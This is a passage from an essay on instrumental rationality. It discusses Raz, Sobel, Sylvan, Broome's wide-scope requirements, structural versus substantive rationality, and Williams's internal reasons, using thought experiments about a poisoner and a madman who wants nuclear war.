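Korsgaard thinks the requirement to take the means to one's ends needs support from another norm. Joseph Raz also criticised instrumentalism, but in "The Myth of Instrumental Rationality" (2005) he denied that there is any distinct requirement of this kind.

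Raz holds that reasons come from what is valuable, so merely adopting an end doesn't make it worth achieving. His facilitative principle is that someone who has an undefeated reason to do something also has a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help her do it. If Peruvian flute music is worth appreciating, she has a reason to seek some out, even if she has never heard of it.

According to Raz, when someone adopts a worthless end and then neglects the means, her capacity to reason isn't working properly, much as a person's eyesight can fail. This doesn't imply that she ought to take the means on that occasion. He adds that the same malfunctions occur where no means are involved. Weakness of will and chronic dithering can stop a man from taking the means to his end, but they can also stop him from adopting an end he thinks he should adopt. Raz concludes that the term "instrumental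 irrationality" doesn't name a special kind of mistake.

Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, doubts that Raz's examples show this. The ditherer may well have the end of not wasting time, in which case he is failing to take the means to one of his ends. Even if the examples work, Sobel thinks the natural response is to broaden instrumental rationality, which could include following one's own recommendations about which ends to adopt as well as taking the means to ends one already has. He compares failures of this broader kind to invalid arguments, and mistakes about what is valuable to false premises. Invalid arguments also come in several kinds, and logicians still talk about validity. People agree more readily about whether an argument is valid than about whether its premises are true, which would explain why instrumental rationality seems less contentious than claims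 about value.

Sobel suggests that Raz could accept much of this by treating rationality as the "subjective shadow" of the facilitative principle, meaning a fallible person's attempt to do what she thinks is worth doing. But Sobel also describes a case that this doesn't cover. Someone decides to go to a party even though he thinks going would be crazy. Guests really ought to bring beer, and he forgets to. He has made a practical mistake, though he wasn't trying to do anything he thought worthwhile. One could reply that he treated the party as worth going to by deciding to go, but then the idea of treating something as valuable would cover anything a person decides to do and would no longer explain much.

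### Values in place of ends

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, accepts that practical reasoning has an order, running from large concerns to small actions, but denies that the order is one of ends and means. When a child builds a toy house out of blocks, laying each block is part of building the house, which is what she wants to do, rather than a means to having a house. Sylvan counts buying the blocks beforehand as a precondition, not a means. Similarly, knocking before entering a friend's room is how to respect the friend's privacy on that occasion, rather than a tool for producing that respect.

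Sylvan would replace talk of doing one thing *in order to* bring about another with talk of acting *for the sake of* a value, such as equality or truth. The second idea is more general. It covers a man who goes to the fridge for the sake of getting some milk, but also a woman who keeps a secret for the sake of a friend, even though the friend isn't something she is trying to bring about. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Sylvan adds that a person who can only explain one action as a means to another will eventually find the whole series pointless.

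Sylvan also argues that something is wrong with people who do treat their own actions purely as means. A factory worker who sees no value in what his hands are doing, and moves them only for the wage, is almost operating himself like a puppet. Sylvan calls this alienation and thinks genuine rational requirements couldn't demand it.

The observation about blocks and knocking is good, and decision theorists can accept it, since they let the description of an outcome include how a person acts as well as what she brings about. The argument from alienation is weaker. A man who takes a dull job to feed his children may have a bad job, but his reasoning seems faultless. Sylvan could say that the man works for the sake of his children, and so isn't fully alienated. But then many ordinary uses of means will pass the test too. When the doctor injects a drug, the injection causes her patient's recovery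 but isn't part of it, and it seems natural to call it a means.

Replacing ends with values doesn't settle which values are acceptable either. Sylvan thinks that nobody can meaningfully act for the ultimate sake of usefulness, so the structure excludes at least that value, but suspects that moral requirements won't follow from the structure. For example, a poisoner could act for the sake of avenging his brother and regard each step, from buying the drug to filling the syringe, as part of the revenge.

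## Is someone who pursues terrible ends efficiently irrational, or only wrong?

The avenging poisoner may carry out his revenge without a mistake. Whether he is irrational depends partly on what "irrational" means, since philosophers use the word both for having attitudes that conflict with each other and for failing to respond to the reasons one has.

### A coherent madman

Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Someone is structurally rational if her beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together, and substantively rational if she responds correctly to her reasons, including reasons for and against her ends.

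Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A socialist and an anarchist would disagree about which belief he should give up, but both can see that the two are inconsistent without knowing anything about his circumstances. Now suppose he intends to bet his life savings on a horse. His attitudes may be perfectly consistent. If we call him irrational, it is because there are strong reasons against the bet, and to judge those reasons we need to know the odds and what he stands to lose.

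The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war. He knows that he can do so only by pressing a certain button, and he intends to press it. His intention fits both his belief and his strongest desire, so he is coherent, but that doesn't settle whether he ought to press the button. He ought to on a desire-based theory of reasons, but presumably ought not to on a value-based one.

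Expected utility theory deals only with whether the preferences of someone who pursues terrible ends efficiently are coherent. Worsnip's *Immorality and Irrationality* accordingly treats maximising expected utility as a candidate requirement of structural rationality. Stephen Darwall took a similar view earlier, in *Impartial Reason* (1983).

Darwall was answering an argument that people's ends, however bad, give them reasons.

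1. It is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the necessary means to one's end.
2. So someone who doesn't intend the means is failing to respond to a reason.
3. So people's reasons depend on their ends.

In Worsnip's version of Darwall's example, Villanelle intends to kill a woman in the most violent way possible and believes this requires a cleaver. If she doesn't intend to use one, her thinking is flawed. But if we infer that she has a decisive reason to use a cleaver, we will have to say the same about anyone whose ends require an atrocity, and moral reasons could never outweigh the reason to commit it.

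Darwall accepted the first step and rejected the second. Villanelle's attitudes clash, and that is a fault even if she has no reason to use a cleaver. We treat beliefs the same way. If Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and that he himself can't, his beliefs are inconsistent, but the first two give him no good reason to believe that he can fly.

### Must the poisoner poison?

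But suppose the poisoner intends to kill his patient and knows from the infallible test that he will succeed only if he intends to give drug C, but he hasn't formed that intention. If coherence requires him to form it, rationality still seems to recommend murder.

Whether rationality requires someone with a terrible end to intend the means to it depends on how we state the requirement. Let E stand for "he has the end and the belief about the means", M for "he intends the means", and R(…) for "rationality requires that …".

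Narrow reading: if E, then R(M).

Wide reading: R(if E, then M).

On the narrow reading, anyone who has the end and the belief must intend the means. The poisoner has both, so rationality requires him to intend to give drug C. Broome's wide reading rules out only having the end and the belief without intending the means, so the poisoner can comply by intending to give C or, like the would-be novelist, by giving up his end.

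If people ought to do whatever rationality requires, the narrow reading implies that the poisoner ought to intend to give the lethal drug just because he has decided to kill someone. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most of them find it unacceptable. The wide reading seems to avoid it, since it implies only that he ought either to intend to give the drug or to change his end or his belief.

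The standard definition of rational action sounds narrow, because it takes the poisoner's utilities and probabilities as given and specifies what he should choose. But we can also read it widely, as forbidding him to combine those utilities and probabilities with the choice of drug A. He could then meet the requirement by ceasing to prefer the death. The theory requires him neither to give up that preference nor to keep it.

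One objection to the wide reading is that it allows too many ways of becoming coherent. The poisoner could also do so by ceasing to believe that C is the lethal drug, which would be absurd if his only ground was that he hadn't yet decided to give it. Broome and other defenders of the wide reading answer that we need a separate rule about what people may base their attitudes on. That seems right, since a rule against holding certain attitudes together needn't specify how to give one up.

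A more serious objection concerns people who can't change their ends. Kieran Setiya developed it in 2007 from an earlier argument by Patricia Greenspan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes someone who can stay in power only by killing a rival, and who can't change his intention to stay in power or his belief about how to do it. The poisoner might be in the same position.

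1. He can't stop intending to kill the patient or believing that only C will do it.
2. So the only way he can satisfy the wide requirement is to intend to give C.
3. If he ought to satisfy a requirement, he ought to do whatever is necessary for satisfying it.
4. So if he ought to be coherent, he ought to intend to give C.

Joseph Raz has a related argument that applies even to a poisoner who could change his mind. He assumes that a reason to do something is also a reason to take any step that would help. Intending to give C would help the poisoner be coherent, so he would have some reason to intend it. Rippon (2011) argues that this assumption is false. Setiya's argument is harder to avoid because it relies only on the weaker assumption that reasons carry over to necessary means.

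Broome rejects even that assumption. Michael Bratman accepts it but thinks that people have reason to be coherent only because coherence is part of governing oneself, and that they lose this reason when they can't change their attitudes. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way argues that three of the main objections to the wide reading rest on the same assumption about what kind of reason supports the requirement, and he defends a version of the reading that doesn't make this assumption.

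A simpler response is to deny that people always ought to be coherent. If the poisoner can't give up his intention to murder, it would be much better for him to dither than to carry it out, and Raz thinks there is nothing valuable in reasoning well on such an occasion. This response blocks the conclusion on either reading. The wide reading still seems to describe the poisoner's fault better, because he would be no less rational if he gave up the murder.

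But if people needn't have any reason to be coherent, it is hard to see why "irrational" is a criticism. Niko Kolodny suggested in 2005 that it seems like one because people who break a requirement of rationality go against what they believe they have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case that doesn't fit this explanation. A woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the plan. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry it out. She is now acting against her own judgement, but in one respect her attitudes fit together better than before.

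### One kind of rationality or two?

Part of the dispute about the madman is over what "rational" means. Broome (2021), in *Rationality versus normativity*, thinks that only coherence deserves to be called rationality. He points out that "reason" has been ambiguous since some of its earliest recorded uses in English, in a religious guide of about 1225, where it can mean an explanation, a consideration in favour of doing something, or a mental faculty. "Rational" appeared in 1398 and was connected only with the faculty. He thinks that philosophers invented its use to mean "responsive to considerations" only recently.

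Broome thinks this explains why Hume's remark about the scratched finger has horrified some readers. They take Hume to be denying that there are reasons against preferring the world's destruction, but Broome thinks Hume was talking only about the faculty of reason.

The history doesn't settle how people use the word now. Many people would call belief in astrology irrational because the evidence is against it, without checking whether the believer's attitudes clash, and most philosophers who study knowledge would agree. Broome also argues, without relying on history, that if two people's minds are exactly alike, one can't be more rational than the other, but one may do what she ought while the other doesn't. Suppose two homeowners each ought to insure their house, and both fill in the form and pay the premium. One homeowner's policy excludes houses with wooden roofs. Her roof is cedar, but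 she never finds out about the exclusion. She has failed to insure her house, but she is no less rational than her neighbour.

Benjamin Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), and Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), think that being rational does mean responding correctly to reasons. They limit this to reasons available to the person, so someone who eats contaminated fish isn't irrational if they had no sign that anything was wrong with it. They could also answer Broome's example by saying that rationality concerns what people intend and believe, and that the woman with the cedar roof intended what she should have. Broome finds it implausible that people's obligations extend only to their own minds, but Kiesewetter and Lord needn't claim that, as long as they apply their theory of rationality only to attitudes.

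The limit doesn't excuse the madman. He knows what a nuclear war would do, so if the deaths of millions are a reason for him not to start one, that reason is available to him.

Kiesewetter holds that when someone's attitudes clash, at least one of them is always unsupported by her reasons, so coherence isn't a separate requirement. This works well for contradictory beliefs, because the evidence can't adequately support both, but less well when each attitude is acceptable by itself. Suppose a woman may either go to the supermarket or stay at home, and knows she can get there only by bike. She has enough reason to intend to go, and also enough reason not to intend to get on her bike, since she needn't go. But if she intends to go and doesn't intend to get on her bike, she is incoherent.

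Kiesewetter replies that she is wasting effort and attention, much as Way said of people who won't take the means to their ends. That may be true of plans, but the reply is harder to apply to probabilities. If the evidence permits a probability of either 0.6 or 0.61 for rain, it also permits either 0.4 or 0.39 for no rain. Someone who gives 0.61 to rain and 0.4 to no rain has two permissible opinions that add up to 1.01. One answer is that such evidence supports a vague opinion rather than permitting a choice between precise ones.

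Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue in *Which Reasons?* that structural rationality isn't responsiveness to reasons of any kind, though they accept that responding to reasons is also a kind of rationality. For example, a fan who overestimates the evidence that her team will win isn't responding correctly to her reasons, but her beliefs needn't conflict with each other.

To see what each view implies, suppose two madmen both know of a decisive reason against starting the war. Both intend to start it and know that they must press the button to do so. One presses it, and the other never forms the intention to press it.

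| View | The madman who presses | The madman who never intends to press | The standard definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality is coherence (Broome) | rational, but doing what he ought not to do | irrational | could be right about rationality, but doesn't tell anyone what they ought to do |
| There are two kinds (Worsnip; Fogal and Worsnip) | structurally rational and substantively irrational | irrational in both ways | covers structural rationality at most |
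| Rationality is responding to reasons (Kiesewetter; Lord) | irrational | irrational | wrong when someone's utilities don't match his reasons |

The disagreement between Broome and Worsnip about the first madman seems to be mostly verbal, because they could agree on everything about him except whether to call his second fault irrationality. Worsnip and Kiesewetter have a substantive disagreement about whether the second madman breaks a rule that the first obeys. Kiesewetter can still distinguish the two men, since only the second has attitudes that would be faulty in any circumstances.

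Worsnip's view describes both men most naturally. But Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that it may be unstable, because once we separate coherence from reasons, we need to explain why anyone should care about coherence. One explanation is that incoherence is usually a sign that a person has made some mistake, even though the second madman's incoherence saves a great many lives.

### Reasons out of reach

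We can agree on how to use "irrational" and still disagree about whether the madman has any reason to stop. We assumed in the table that he does, but the Humean thinks the madman may have no such reason if nothing he cares about counts against the war.

Philippa Foot argued in a 1972 paper that someone who sees no reason to obey morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She concluded that moral requirements don't necessarily give people reasons. Worsnip thinks she switched between the two senses of "irrational", being inconsistent and ignoring reasons. Someone can ignore a reason without being inconsistent, so the villain's consistency doesn't show that he had no reason to behave better.

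Worsnip supports this with the case of Ben, who wants very much to avoid doing wrong. Ben eats meat because he believes, without good grounds, that animal suffering matters little. Suppose eating meat is wrong because of that suffering. Ben then has a reason to stop, even if reasons depend on desires, because stopping would serve his desire to avoid wrongdoing. Yet most people would be as reluctant to call him irrational as they are to call the villain irrational. So reluctance to call someone irrational can't be good evidence that the person lacks a reason.

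Bernard Williams has a more careful argument for the Humean side. Williams calls a reason internal if a person could come to be moved by it through sound deliberation from what he already cares about. This deliberation can include correcting false beliefs and imagining outcomes more fully. Even a poisoner who hates his patient may therefore have an internal reason to stop if, for instance, he loves his own daughter and would lose his desire to kill once he really thought about the patient's children. An external reason would apply to him even if no such deliberation could move him. Williams argued that there are no external reasons, and Worsnip reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

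1. If someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for that reason to explain his doing it.
2. An external reason doesn't depend on his motives, so it could explain what he does only if he came to believe that he had it.
3. In coming to believe this, he would have to be thinking about the matter correctly. So if he deliberated rationally, he would come to be moved by the reason, whatever he cared about before.
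4. But rational deliberation produces a new motive only by starting from an old one.
5. So any reason that could move him in this way was internal all along.

Worsnip replies that "rational" is ambiguous here too. If deliberating rationally means making one's attitudes coherent, a believer in external reasons can reject step 3, since the madman's attitudes are already coherent. If it includes responding correctly to reasons, she can accept something like step 3 and reject step 4. She thinks that a madman who responded correctly would recognise that the deaths of millions count against the war and be moved by that. Insisting that he could be moved only by something he already cared about would assume what Williams was trying to prove.

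This seems to be a good reply to the argument, but it doesn't show that there are any external reasons. Defenders of external reasons still need positive examples, such as Parfit's cases about agony. Williams could also say that, psychologically, people form new motives only from old ones. Worsnip thinks Williams's opponents should deny this, and that at best Williams gets a standoff. They can point out that people often change their beliefs because they see that the evidence requires it, apparently without a prior desire to follow the evidence. They can then ask why intentions should be different.

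The hardest case for both sides is a madman whom no amount of reflection would move. Wallace and Kiesewetter say that believers in external reasons typically agree with Williams that it must be possible for a person to acquire the relevant motive by reflecting on his reasons. If "possible" means possible for this man with the mind he has, he may have no reason to spare anyone. If it means possible for a version of him who responded to reasons better than he can, he can have the reason but will never act on it. Many people will think that the deaths count against his pressing the button whatever his mind is like. Williams would have to say that this shows only how terrible the act is.

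### Whether to argue, blame, treat or restrain

If the poisoner has a false belief or incoherent preferences, we can argue with him on his own terms, though correcting him might only make him more effective at poisoning. If he is coherent and well informed, we have to look for something he already cares about or try to get him to see the patient differently. Williams and his opponents could recommend the same conversation. If it failed and no better one could have succeeded, Williams would conclude that the poisoner had no reason to stop, while his opponents would conclude that he had one and couldn't see it.

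The poisoner can be blamed even if he is coherent. If anything, a man who knows exactly what he is doing is easier to blame than one who is confused. Worsnip exempts people from the charge of irrationality if, through no fault of their own, they don't know what morality requires, and many would exempt them from blame too. The outcome may not matter much either. Broome finds it plausible that two people whose minds are alike are equally moral, even if luck makes one of them more harmful. On that view, a madman whose button turned out to be disconnected would be no better a person than one whose button started a war.

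Still, it might seem unfair to blame someone for ignoring a reason he didn't have. Williams suggested in "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1989) that blame can work by appealing to a person's wish to be respected by people he respects, which may give him a reason he would otherwise lack. If the poisoner doesn't care what anyone thinks of him, blame won't give him such a reason, though other people could still condemn what he did.

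Treatment is appropriate if the madman is ill, but we can't tell whether he is from the wickedness of his end or from his coherence. We would need other evidence, such as delusions or a compulsion he wants to be rid of. It also matters which fault a doctor treats. The man who never intends to press the button would become more coherent if she helped him follow through on his plans, but he would then start a nuclear war. She should try to change his end, and leave his indecision alone until she has succeeded.

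Whether restraining the madman is justified depends on how likely he is to do harm, how bad the harm would be and whether there is a gentler way to prevent it. A bystander can justifiably hold his arm without knowing whether he has an external reason to stop. His efficiency does matter, because a man who acts efficiently and has a working button leaves others less time to try anything else.
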